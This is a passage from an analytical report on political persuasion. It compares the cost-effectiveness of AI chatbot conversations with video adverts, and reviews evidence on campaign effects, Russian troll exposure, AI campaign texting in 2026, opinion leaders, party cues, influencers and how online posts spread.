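The comparison assumes that adverts keep 1 per cent of their survey effect and chatbots keep all of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both choices, and say they picked the low figure for adverts because campaign effects in the field are often minimal and experts tend to overrate their own ability to judge persuasion. But the result depends almost completely on the 1 per cent figure, as repeating the calculation with the other answers from the expert survey shows. The last column uses Google's own quoted prices for these adverts, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, instead of the $50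 that practitioners reported.

| Share of survey effect kept by adverts | Effect per viewer | Cost per persuaded voter at $50 per thousand | Cost at Google's quoted prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | 0.05 points | $100 | $5.40–$16.20 |
| 14% (median answer) | 0.7 points | About $7 | $0.39–$1.16 |
| 60% (highest answer) | 3 points | $1.67 | $0.09–$0.27 |

With the median answer, the advert costs about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot costs seven to ten times as much. Adverts become cheaper than every method of recruiting people to a chatbot once they keep a little over 2 per cent of their survey effect, which is well below the median answer. At Google's quoted prices, they are cheaper even with the 1 per cent assumption.

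Applying the same 14 per cent to the chatbot would be unfair, and would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. The discount for adverts largely accounts for inattention, since a viewer can look away while an unskippable advert plays, but somebody typing replies to a chatbot has to be attentive. The chatbot loses most of its potential audience at *t*, when 99 people in 100 ignore the invitation, and its cost already includes the adverts needed to recruit the one who accepts.

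Still, the estimate for the chatbot is probably somewhat too favorable. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and concluded that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta. Their cost estimate also counts anyone who sent a single message as having had a full conversation, whereas the median participant in the experiments took four turns. Counting only people who sent at least two messages raises the cost of the $1 invitation from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter. If the effect among those people were half what it was in the survey, that cost would double.

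Cheaper recruitment would reduce the cost of chatbot persuasion more than better models would. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found newer chatbots about 50 per cent more persuasive than a campaign video. If that advantage lasted five weeks, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49. To match an advert's $7, one conversation would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 points, and no experiment has found an effect close to that. With the 2025 model, a campaign would match the advert if it could start conversations for 36 cents each.

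The exercise also bears on the earlier worry about comparing formats. It assumes that a conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as a video advert, the kind of gap that Tappin expects to be rare. But so few people accept the $1 invitation to a conversation that seeing it moves someone by only 0.044 points on average, compared with 0.05 for seeing the video. With the experts' median answer, the video would be about 16 times as effective for each person reached.

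### Field evidence on campaigns and on Russian accounts

Chen and colleagues' experiments measured support for a policy, although they call the people persuaded "votes". Changing which candidate people vote for is much harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 existing field experiments on doorstep visits, phone calls, mail and adverts, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

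They found that campaigns did persuade voters in some cases. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. Another was when campaigns contacted people months before polling day and measured the effect immediately, though it had faded by the election. Contact could also work in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters cannot rely on a party label. A local argument about a driving charge looks more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, so the group has better prospects than the headline figure suggests.

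This evidence supports a large discount for adverts in general elections, but it doesn't justify limiting that discount to adverts. If partisan voters ignore a canvasser on the doorstep, they may well ignore a chatbot too, and if the real-world effect is zero, no method can persuade them at any price.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election and Its Relationship to Attitudes and Voting Behavior* (Eady et al., 2023) combined a repeated survey of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. The campaign produced plenty of content, but one per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures to the Russian accounts. The most exposed users mostly identified strongly as Republicans, so they were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, whom the campaign favoured. Even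 in the last month before the election, the average user had about four Russian posts a day in their feed, against 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

People wrote those posts, but better writing would not have changed who saw them. Several million exposures can come from a small group of people seeing the posts many times. Those may also be the people whose opinions can shift least. The formula uses the number of people reached, so an operation that reports only views or impressions will look larger than it is.

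Eady and colleagues did not randomise who saw the posts, so they could have missed a small effect. Their data covered only Twitter, and they counted people as exposed only if they could have seen the posts there. Someone who heard a Russian claim on the evening news instead would be counted as unexposed.

### Easy production and stubborn opinion

Nyhan and colleagues draw on this kind of evidence in the May 2026 version of *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* to argue that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform how people relate to politics. On their account, people who follow politics closely will get more of it, while people who avoid it will mostly go on avoiding it.

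There are good reasons to think that the difficulty of getting an audience limits direct AI persuasion. Political content was already abundant before language models, and readers had little time for it, so making it cheaper to produce shouldn't change much. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own experiments found the largest lead for AI over human persuaders, concede that prior attitudes and limited attention have long made durable persuasion difficult at scale, and that AI "does not obviously remove either constraint". Platforms can also make it harder to reach an audience by checking who is behind an account, and they have more reason to do so as AI improves.

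Nyhan and colleagues do expect AI to matter in two areas. It makes production and monitoring easier for actors with little capacity of their own, perhaps a small party or a poor government. States that control AI development may also build their preferred narratives into the technology. These states don't have to win an audience for their message, because people come to the chatbot with their own questions.

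The weakest part of their forecast is the assumption that patterns of exposure will stay roughly as they are. Campaigns have had few conversations with voters partly because each one took so much labor. A campaign could send a leaflet to everyone but could talk with only as many voters as its volunteers had time for. If software can hold the conversations, campaigns have a reason to start far more of them, and some American campaigns began doing so in 2026.

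### AI text conversations in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, so they have voters' phone numbers, but they lacked people to answer the replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns that use language models loaded with approved material to respond. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about, and in some cases it tries to change their minds.

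One of its users was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS News that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He is close to the sort of actor Nyhan and colleagues have in mind, a candidate in an uphill race with too few staff and volunteers to reach voters himself.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court election earlier in 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with the Democrats, hired a company called Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The company's chatbot texted voters whom the group had identified as undecided. It introduced itself as a virtual assistant and, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that recipients could text back at any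 time during the rest of the campaign.

KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the company messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. That is about one conversation for every hundred people, almost the same rate as Chen and colleagues got from Meta by offering a dollar. If each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect from the tuition experiment, the chatbot would have won Taylor about 500 supporters. She won by a large margin, so the chatbot can't have decided the race.

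Vendors also give higher figures. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of recipients reply, but also a tally of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, again about one in a hundred. Both figures may be right, since a reply can be a single word or a request to stop. All of these numbers come from companies selling the service, and they measure conversations, not whether people changed their minds. A campaign could find out more by leaving a random tenth of its list untexted and surveying everyone afterwards.

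NPR reports that Convos was aiming to work for more than 100 campaigns. If 100 campaigns each matched Wisconsin, they would have a million conversations and, on the same generous assumption, gain about 50,000 supporters, or 500 per race. That could decide a very close contest, though most races are smaller than a statewide one and would have fewer people to text. If campaigns used AI for a billion texts, a fraction of what they now send, a response rate of 1 per cent would give 10 million conversations and half a million people persuaded.

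That last figure is large enough to take seriously, but several things would reduce it. Campaigns text the same people repeatedly, so a billion texts would reach far fewer than a billion people. Both parties would use the tool, and many of the gains would cancel out. The novelty of a campaign that replies would wear off, and some people in the texting industry have already told NPR that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. People who reply are also likely to be more interested in politics than those who don't. On Zaller's account, such people are the best able to recognise and resist the other side's arguments, so the 5-point effect might not hold for them.

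Disclosing that the persuader is an AI seems to be a smaller obstacle. In their 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a person and to others as an AI, and found no difference in how much it persuaded them. But the participants were paid to talk to it, so the experiment could not measure how many would ignore a text from a virtual assistant but answer one from a volunteer. Campaigns also have reasons to be cautious. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse.

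The growth of AI texting weakens the strongest version of the sceptical case. Conversations no longer depend on how many volunteers a campaign has, and a voter who keeps the number can start another at no cost. If the effects of repeated conversations add up, a one-off estimate like the 500 supporters in Wisconsin would be too low. But in the 2026 figures, as with the Meta adverts, the limit is still that 99 people in 100 don't take up the offer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention an exception for texts from somebody the recipient already knows. Messages between friends can be unusually effective, but recipients don't know a campaign's chatbot in that way.

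## What opinion leaders add: reach, trust and party cues

A campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot and gain that audience's trust, but an opinion leader who repeats the campaign's message may already have both. Research on this possibility began in one Ohio county in the age of radio.

### The two-step flow and its critics

In 1940, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how voters in Erie County chose between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. They interviewed a panel of 600 residents about once a month from May to November. Few switched from one candidate to the other, and those who did change their minds often mentioned other people as the reason.

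To find the influential residents, the researchers asked people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked their advice on a political question. Those who said yes also followed the campaign more closely in newspapers and on the radio. *The People's Choice* (1944) therefore suggested that ideas often flow from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to less active citizens.

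The researchers measured who claimed to give political advice and how much attention those people paid to the media, but only inferred that ideas flowed from the media through those people to others. Because they chose residents at random, they rarely interviewed both a leader and that leader's followers, so they could not trace any idea from a newspaper to a reader and on to a neighbour.

Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to fill this gap in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. The women described recent changes in their choices of groceries, fashion and films, and in their opinions on public affairs. When a woman said somebody had influenced her, interviewers tried to find that person and ask about the conversation. About two-thirds of those they reached confirmed it. This was direct evidence for the second step, from leader to follower.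 But it depended on memory, and people may remember a conversation more easily than something they read in a newspaper. The evidence for the first step, from media to leader, was still that leaders used the media more.

Later researchers found that much news reaches people without passing through opinion leaders. In a study published in 1960, Deutschmann and Danielson asked people how they had learned of major events such as President Eisenhower's stroke, and most had heard directly from the media. This is a weaker objection to a theory of persuasion than to a theory of news, since someone can learn of an event from television and then ask a friend what to make of it. Katz conceded in 1957 that opinion leaders, although they read a lot, were mostly influenced by other people, so the chain of influence could have many steps and it was unclear where it started.

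The sociologist Todd Gitlin objected in 1978 that the Decatur study defined influence too narrowly. It treated a change of grocery brand and a change of political opinion as the same kind of event, and it counted only short-term changes in individuals. This definition left out the media's power to decide which subjects people argue about. He also pointed out that, in the study's figures, more than half of the reported changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the women could remember.

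Gitlin's point about subjects applies to most experiments in this field, which measure movement for or against a position. If the radio host's chart led people to discuss only closed shops when they talked about the driving charge, it would have affected the debate even if every listener still supported the charge.

Twitter later let researchers observe part of what the Erie County team had inferred. Wu, Hofman, Mason and Watts (2011), in *Who Says What to Whom on Twitter*, separated media outlets, celebrities, organisations and bloggers from ordinary users, then tracked the links each group posted. Nearly half of the media links that reached a sample of ordinary users came through an intermediary. Most intermediaries were ordinary users too, but they had more followers and received more from the media than the people they passed links to, much as the two-step theory predicts.

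This is good evidence about the path information takes. It also means about half of the media links arrived directly. But a link in somebody's feed is only a chance of exposure, so the data can't show whether anyone read it, or whether a link from a friend was more convincing than the same link from a newspaper.

### Influencers as a new kind of leader

*Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm* (Harff, Stehr and Schmuck, 2025) returns to three criteria for an opinion leader that Katz proposed in 1957, in order to include influencers in this line of research: the values a person represents, the number of people they know, and their interest in or knowledge of a subject. Katz later argued for abandoning the concept because leaders were so hard to identify, but Harff and colleagues prefer to refine it.

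Opinion leaders can be classified by their status and by how personally they communicate. A neighbour has a small network but real relationships with the people in it. A celebrity has a huge audience, built with the help of television stations, agents and producers, but interacts with it little. Influencers also have a mass audience, but they built it themselves, and they talk about their private lives, answer comments and run polls. Followers may come to feel that they know an influencer who doesn't know them, which psychologists call a parasocial relationship.

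Harff and colleagues expect this closeness to make influencers more persuasive than ordinary celebrities. But their paper is theoretical, and people can feel close to someone and still ignore their politics. Testing the idea requires experiments in which researchers control what a leader says or whom people follow.

Such experiments could detect any of three contributions from opinion leaders. Leaders may reach people the original sender could not. They may lend credibility, so the same claim convinces more of those who hear it. They may also signal where a group stands, which could sway a loyal member who hears no argument. In the formula, the additional audience adds to *R*, while credibility and the group signal raise *e*.

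### Letters from state legislators

For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), Broockman and Butler persuaded eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest to let them randomise real letters to constituents. For each legislator, they picked four positions likely to be unpopular in the district, on subjects such as decriminalising marijuana, the minimum wage and policy towards undocumented immigrants. They surveyed voters by telephone and dropped the few who already agreed with all four positions. Some of the rest then received a letter, on official letterhead, in which their legislator took a position they did not share.

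A week after the letters arrived, interviewers called again for what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Constituents who had been sent a legislator's position were significantly more likely to hold it than those who had not. The first experiment involved one legislator and 1,146 voters, and its control group received no letter. In the second, with the other seven legislators, letters that barely justified the position worked about as well as letters that gave extensive arguments.

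Voters who learned that their representative held a view they opposed did not rate him or her any worse. Broockman and Butler conclude that citizens often defer to politicians' judgment, at least on some issues. Letters with more arguments were no more persuasive, which also suggests that people were not weighing the arguments.

The result is striking because the participants were reading their own mail and did not know it was part of an experiment. But only just over half of the people sent a letter in the first experiment remembered receiving anything from the legislator that year, as did 20 per cent of the control group. The follow-up survey reached only 33 per cent of the original respondents in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second, and these people were somewhat older or more politically engaged than the rest. A survey one week later also can't show whether the new opinions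 lasted.

More importantly for the relayed route, the experiments did not test the same letters from a stranger. They show that a legislator can move opinion with very little argument, but not how much of the effect came from the legislator. A plain statement of the same position from an unknown group might have moved some people too. Official letterhead also combined several advantages, including the authority of an office, a local connection and, for Democratic voters, a party signal.

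According to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014), Butler found the results surprising because constituents often know little about their state legislators. He expected larger effects from a president or a member of Congress. His expectation is plausible, but voters have already heard famous politicians' positions, and these politicians have more committed opponents.

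### Party cues that contradict each other

A Republican who agrees with a Republican president may be following him, or may have chosen the party because she already held those views. Donald Trump made it easier to tell these two explanations apart. BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* explains that he had made statements for and against a range of controversial policies, so researchers could truthfully attribute either side to him.

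Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some survey respondents that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, and gave a control group no information about his position. Many Republicans moved towards the position attributed to him, whether it was liberal or conservative. Those most likely to do so included strong Republicans, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservative. The result for self-described conservatives is odd, because someone with firm conservative principles should not have become more favourable to a liberal policy because Trump had endorsed it.

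This is stronger evidence for a group signal than the letters provide, because the cue contained no argument and sometimes went against the party's usual position. It still doesn't separate loyalty to the party from trust in Trump. Some respondents may also have been expressing support for him when they answered, the kind of lip service that Zaller worried about. The legislators' experiments were less open to this problem, because the second telephone survey did not mention the letter before asking about the issue.

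Cues also have limits. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* repeated the basic design and asked respondents how much they cared about each issue. Republicans were less likely to follow Trump towards a liberal position on an issue they considered important. When he took the conservative position, his cue had more effect on Republicans who cared about the issue. A resident who drives into the city every day might therefore ignore a party leader who defends the driving charge, but oppose the charge more strongly if the leader attacks it.

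In practice, people usually hear leaders and arguments together. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether a leader's opposition stops followers from being persuaded by the other side's arguments. They showed 4,531 Americans messages with arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

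The messages were about as persuasive with the opposing cue as without it. The cues also shifted opinion, often by more than the messages did, and the two effects seemed to add together. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by four points and a leader's opposition lowers it by six. Support among people who receive both would be two points lower than among people who receive neither, but four points higher than among people who hear only the leader.

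A chatbot's arguments should still persuade people whose party leader disagrees, as Coppock would expect, but the leader can cancel the gain with a single sentence.

### Five months with content creators

The most informative test of influencers took place during the 2024 American election. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Between August and December, they encouraged participants to follow five unfamiliar creators whom an algorithm had matched to each person's interests.

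The study used three pools of 20 creators each. Political creators mostly covered news and politics from a progressive, often partisan, angle, and 77 per cent of their videos were political. Mostly apolitical creators covered subjects such as food, fashion and celebrities but occasionally discussed public policy from a liberal point of view, and about 20 per cent of their videos were political. Non-political creators served as a placebo, and about 10 per cent of their videos were political. The researchers assigned just under half of the participants to one of the two progressive pools and just under a quarter to the placebo pool. The rest received either a text and email every two weeks with short summaries of progressive policy messages, or nothing.

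The apolitical creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that paid each of them to make around ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on health, democracy, the economy or climate change. The programme supplied information and feedback, and the creators presented the information in their own voices. This is a nearly pure example of the relayed route, in which an organisation provides the material and someone whom viewers chose for other reasons delivers it. The design did not depend on who, or what, first wrote the material.

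Getting people to watch was hard even with personalised recommendations. The researchers gave some participants only the recommendations, offered others $1 for each creator they followed, and offered a third group $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed about the creators' videos. The quizzes asked about non-political details to avoid teaching the political content. Participants in the quiz group watched roughly 60 videos from their five creators over the study. The other two approaches raised viewing by only about 30 per cent as much, and correct recall of the videos by about 15 per cent as much. The main results therefore describe people who were paid to watch.

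The table shows the effects in the quiz group relative to people the researchers paid to watch non-political creators, and relative to the control group, which received nothing. Policy views are measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.15 would move a person in the exact middle of the sample past about 6 per cent of the others.

| Outcome | Apolitical creators, against placebo | Political creators, against placebo | Apolitical creators, against control | Political creators, against control |
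|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about political news, late October | +5 points | +14 points | +10 points | +19 points |
| Liberal policy views, late October | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Gave to a liberal cause, January | +7 points | +3 points | +13 points | +8 points |
| Said they had voted for Kamala Harris | +2 points | +6 points | −2 points | +3 points |

The policy result depends heavily on the comparison group. Both kinds of progressive creator made people more liberal relative to the placebo group, but neither shift was distinguishable from zero relative to the control group. This is partly because the placebo group moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the right. Chmel and colleagues suggest that paying these mostly liberal-leaning young people to use social media exposed them to more conservative content than they were used to, and that the progressive creators offset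 this. The explanation is reasonable, but they could not observe everything participants saw, and the rightward shift was only weakly significant. By January, the differences in policy views had disappeared.

Donations are better evidence. In January, each participant divided $100 among up to two of ten organisations, knowing that the researchers would carry out 50 randomly selected choices. In the control group, 61 per cent gave to at least one liberal cause. Following apolitical creators raised that share by 13 percentage points, and following political ones raised it by 8. After the researchers corrected for testing 94 comparisons, the effects on donations and political knowledge held up best. The results for policy and party attitudes were much less certain, with up to a 30 per cent chance that a given finding was false.

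The vote result deserves even more caution. Harris's six-point gain is relative to the placebo group, and the gain relative to the control group was about half as large and hard to distinguish from chance. Democrats made no similar gain in House races, and in Senate races the estimated effect relative to the placebo group was negative for them. The creators in the experiment also had no detectable effect on whether people voted, even though they sometimes encouraged voting.

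These effects are fairly large compared with those in other research on American media. Chmel and colleagues compare them with an experiment by Broockman and Kalla, who paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for almost six hours a week over four weeks and found slightly smaller changes in attitudes. Another team found that about 140 mostly like-minded political adverts on Facebook or Instagram made almost no difference in 2020. But Chmel and colleagues' participants earned money for paying attention to the creators, while people can scroll past an advert.

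Two of the five researchers were involved in running the Better Internet Initiative. They helped design the study and interpret the results but had no access to the data, and the team registered its analysis in advance. When participants listed likely purposes of the research, 73 per cent included the influence of creators on political attitudes. Chmel and colleagues doubt that people gave liberal answers to please the researchers, partly because those who followed apolitical creators noticed no liberal shift in what they watched.

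### Political and apolitical creators compared

Participants watched roughly 60 videos, of which about 46 would have been political in the political group and 12 in the apolitical group. But the two groups' policy views and donations moved by similar amounts. Chmel and colleagues conclude that apolitical creators were far more persuasive per political video, and attribute this to trust. Participants rated apolitical creators at least a quarter of a point more trustworthy on a five-point scale.

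Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. If the first dozen videos on a theme have most of the effect and the next 34 add little, apolitical creators would look more efficient even if viewers trusted both kinds of creator equally. The content also differed. The apolitical creators' programme videos were educational and concentrated on the policy areas the survey measured, while political creators spent much of their time on parties, politicians and the news.

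The link between trust and persuasion within each group is also ambiguous. People who trusted their creators more showed larger effects, but they rated their trust after weeks of viewing, and coming to agree with a creator may have increased that trust. When the researchers instead used trust levels predicted from information collected before the study, the pattern was similar but less precisely estimated.

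Political creators did better than apolitical ones at teaching people the news, and probably at changing feelings about the parties. They linked policy to Harris and Trump by name, which the apolitical creators could not do in their non-partisan videos. A group fighting a local charge on driving might therefore prefer a popular food blogger who worries about city-centre restaurants, while a party trying to win an election may need someone who will openly take its side.

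The experiment introduced people to new creators. The paper argues that long-standing followers would trust those creators more, so the measured effects would be an underestimate. However, a creator like the food blogger may lose part of the audience by turning to politics. The paper cites a study by Kim and York, which found that people who often commented on Instagram influencers' posts disengaged when the influencers suddenly became political after the start of the Israel–Hamas conflict.

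### How strong the evidence is for each contribution

The argument that opinion leaders add **audience** rests mostly on follower counts. The median apolitical creator in the experiment had 347,000 followers and the median political creator had 543,000, while the group's own accounts reach 10,000 residents. Wu and colleagues' data confirm that a large share of media content reaches people through intermediaries rather than directly from the source. It is uncertain how many followers see and take in any particular post. The creator experiment provides little evidence about ordinary reach because participants were paid an average of about $113 each for the quizzes alone, although after the quizzes ended they still watched several of their creators' videos a week.

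A rough calculation suggests that a large audience matters even when each relay has a small effect. If the six-point gap in votes for Harris is taken at face value and spread evenly over 46 political videos, each video accounts for about 0.13 points. The radio host in the earlier example had 90,000 listeners, half of whom took the message in. An effect of 0.13 points would change about 60 of them, compared with 360 under the original assumption of a two-point effect that faded by more than half. Adding the 40 people from the group's own audience gives about 100, compared with 60 for the refined message without the host. The relayed route's advantage therefore falls from nearly sevenfold to less than twofold.

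That estimate is crude, because some videos probably persuade more than others and a vote is harder to change than a view on a local charge. Still, the months-long effects of following a creator don't apply to a single mention.

The evidence for **credibility** is suggestive at best. The cleanest test would have a trusted person and a stranger deliver the same words to similar audiences. The legislators' experiments didn't include a stranger for comparison. The creator experiment came closer by including texts and emails that summarised similar policy messages without a creator. These raised giving to liberal causes by about five points, less than half the effect of the apolitical creators. But five bullet points a fortnight are much less content than dozens of videos, so the difference can't be attributed to trust alone. On policy views before the election, neither kind of creator clearly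 outperformed the texts and emails.

Experiments on the **signal of group position** are stronger, because researchers have randomised the signal. Barber and Pope showed that a party leader's endorsement could move followers in either direction, and Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that cues often outweighed arguments across 24 issues. Both studies relied on surveys and used national leaders whom everyone already recognised. The legislators' letters suggest that position-taking also works in ordinary life, though we can't tell from them how much of the effect was partisan. A dispute over a driving charge might begin without party cues. If a well-known politician then adopts the group's chart, the politician's supporters could turn against the charge because the politician opposes it, with little regard for the chart's quality.

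Opinion leaders can add reach, trust and party cues to material without knowing that a machine produced it, but they have to choose to use it. AI's marginal contribution is hardest to establish at this step. The Better Internet Initiative recruited creators by paying them and offering well-prepared information. A group with a language model could prepare similar information more cheaply, but it would still need creators who wanted it, and many creators already have more topics than they can cover.

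## How content spreads online and who accounts for most of it

The audiences of politicians and creators can pass a message on. If a councillor reposts the group's chart, some of her followers may repost it to theirs, and each follower who does becomes another relayer in the formula for reach. If such sharing regularly carried posts from small accounts to huge audiences, a group with 50,000 AI-written posts would hardly need the radio host. Several research teams have traced who reshared what from whom, in some cases for about a billion posts, so there is good evidence on how often this happens.

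### The shape of a cascade

A cascade is the tree of accounts that share a post. The account that first posted it is the root, and a line joins every other account to the one it reshared the post from. People who only read the post are not in the tree, so a cascade of 100 accounts may have an audience of many thousands.

Cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. A celebrity's post may get 100 reshares directly from fans, while a rumour may get 100 by passing from one person to the next. To measure the difference, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, defined structural virality as the average distance between all pairs of accounts in a cascade:

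**structural virality = sum of the distances between all ordered pairs of accounts ÷ n(n − 1)**

Here *n* is the number of accounts, and the distance between two accounts is the number of steps between them along the tree. "Ordered" means that A to B and B to A count as separate pairs, which makes *n(n − 1)* pairs in total.

With the celebrity included, the first cascade has 101 accounts and 10,100 ordered pairs. The celebrity is one step from each of the 100 fans, which adds 200 to the sum of distances when counted in both directions. Any two fans are two steps apart, because the path between them runs through the celebrity, so the 9,900 ordered pairs of fans add 19,800. The total is 20,000, and dividing by 10,100 gives an average of about 1.98. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020) gives the general result for n accounts, 2(n − 1)/n, which approaches 2 as n grows but never reaches it. A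 larger broadcast would therefore score almost the same.

The rumour's 101 accounts form a single chain, with 100 pairs of neighbours, 99 pairs two steps apart, and so on down to one pair 100 steps apart. Counting each pair in both directions gives 10,100 distances that add up to 343,400, so the average distance, or structural virality, is 34. Real cascades usually fall between a pure broadcast and a single chain. If ten people reshare a post and nine others reshare it from each of them, the cascade also has 101 accounts, but its structural virality is about 3.6.

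The measure can occasionally mislead. Two large broadcasts joined by a long chain would score highly, although nearly everyone got the post from one of two accounts. Goel and colleagues tried three other measures on their data and reached much the same conclusions.

### How rarely posts spread far

Most posts don't spread. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) tracked seven kinds of online product, including news stories and videos on Twitter, an online game and a paid calling service. In 73 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the product, the first adopter passed it on to nobody. Only 1 to 6 per cent of all adoptions were more than one step away from someone who had adopted it independently.

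In each of the seven cases, fewer than a tenth of adoptions belonged to cascades of more than ten people, so a few giant cascades did not account for most of the sharing. The four largest cascades, all on Twitter, spread only a few steps, and in two of them almost everyone had reshared from a single account with a very large following. By contrast, the 1918 pandemic may account for the majority of human bird flu infections in history, even though most jumps of bird flu to humans have probably infected very few people.

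Seven products might have been too few to include a true epidemic, so the 2016 study by Goel and colleagues covered about a billion cascades. From a year of Twitter posts starting in July 2011, they took nearly every link to a set of popular news, video, image and petition sites. The average cascade contained 1.3 accounts, and only one in 4,000 reached 100 accounts.

Those successful cascades ranged from pure broadcasts to long branching trees, but the larger ones were hardly more viral in structure than the smaller ones. Among images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, median structural virality was below 3. If these posts had spread mainly from person to person, the biggest should have had the longest chains. Goel and colleagues infer that the size of a post's largest broadcast is the best single explanation for its popularity. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) describes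 a similar pattern on the Chinese platform Weibo, where broadcasts dominated the very largest cascades.

Political material fits this pattern less well than celebrity videos do. Popular petitions had a median structural virality of between 7 and 8, about the same as a tree that branches for three or four generations. For news stories, the figure rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 accounts to just under 8 in the largest cascades. Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions depend on ordinary people to spread them because few very large accounts post them.

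If these figures applied to the group opposing the driving charge, about one post in 4,000 would be reshared by at least 100 accounts, or about 12 of its 50,000 posts. Roughly one in 100,000 would be reshared by at least 1,000 accounts, so the whole batch would have a little under a 40 per cent chance of producing even one. AI makes the posts almost free to produce, which is a real advantage. However, the figures come from links posted by all kinds of users, including very popular ones, and hundreds of new accounts with few followers would probably do worse.

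The data are also old. In 2011 and 2012, Twitter mostly showed people posts from accounts they followed, whereas TikTok and many newer feeds recommend posts by strangers. A recommendation algorithm can give a small account a large audience without anybody resharing its post. This would still be a broadcast, but the platform would be doing it, so the group might not need a famous ally.

### Why the first audience usually decides the total

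A short calculation shows how much a good start matters. Let *S* be the first wave of reshares, those that come directly from the original post, and let *R* be the average number of further reshares that each reshare produces. The second wave then contains *SR* reshares, the third *SR²*, and so on:

*T = S + SR + SR² + SR³ + …*

Multiplying everything by *R* gives the same series without its first term:

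*RT = SR + SR² + SR³ + …*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *T − RT = S*, and therefore:

**total reshares = S / (1 − R)**

This holds only if *R* is below 1, so that each wave is smaller than the last. If each reshare produced more than one other, the post would keep spreading until it ran out of new people to reach. Posts almost never pass this threshold, unlike diseases that cause epidemics.

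The Twitter averages allow a rough estimate of *R*. With 1.3 accounts per cascade, 1,000 original posts lead to about 300 reshares. Goel and colleagues found that 99 per cent of all posts were either originals or first-wave reshares, so about 13 of the 300 reshares came in later waves. *R* is therefore about 13/300, or 0.04, and the first wave makes up about 96 per cent of all reshares.

Suppose the group's account has 10,000 followers and one in 100 reshares its chart, so that *S* is 100. With an *R* of 0.1, more than double the Twitter average, the total is 111 reshares. If the radio host posts the same chart to 100,000 followers who behave the same way, the total is 1,111. Doubling *R* to 0.2 would raise the group's total only to 125. To match the host from its own account, the group would need a chart with an *R* of 0.91.

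As *R* approaches 1, small differences between messages start to have a large effect on the total. Raising *R* from 0.90 to 0.95, for example, doubles it. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2007) used the formula in *Viral Marketing for the Real World* to argue that companies should run large advertising campaigns that are easy to share, rather than hope for an epidemic. In their examples, *S* is the number of people in the first audience and the total is the number of people reached.

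| Campaign | First audience | Total reached | Total ÷ first audience | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide Coldwater detergent | 960,954 | 1,001,633 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Gun-control petition | 22,582 | 54,172 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| Hurricane Katrina appeal | 7,064 | 30,608 | 4.3 | 0.77 |

People were much more eager to share the hurricane appeal than the detergent campaign, but the detergent campaign still reached over 30 times as many people because it started with nearly a million. These campaigns illustrate the formula but don't test it, because the values of *R* appear to have been calculated from the totals.

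The counts for each wave suggest that *R* isn't constant. The detergent's first audience brought in 36 others per 1,000 people, while the people who heard from them brought in 140 per 1,000. People may act more readily on a message from a friend than on a company's email, or the friends of keen sharers may be keen sharers too. The later waves were so small that they added only 4 per cent to the total.

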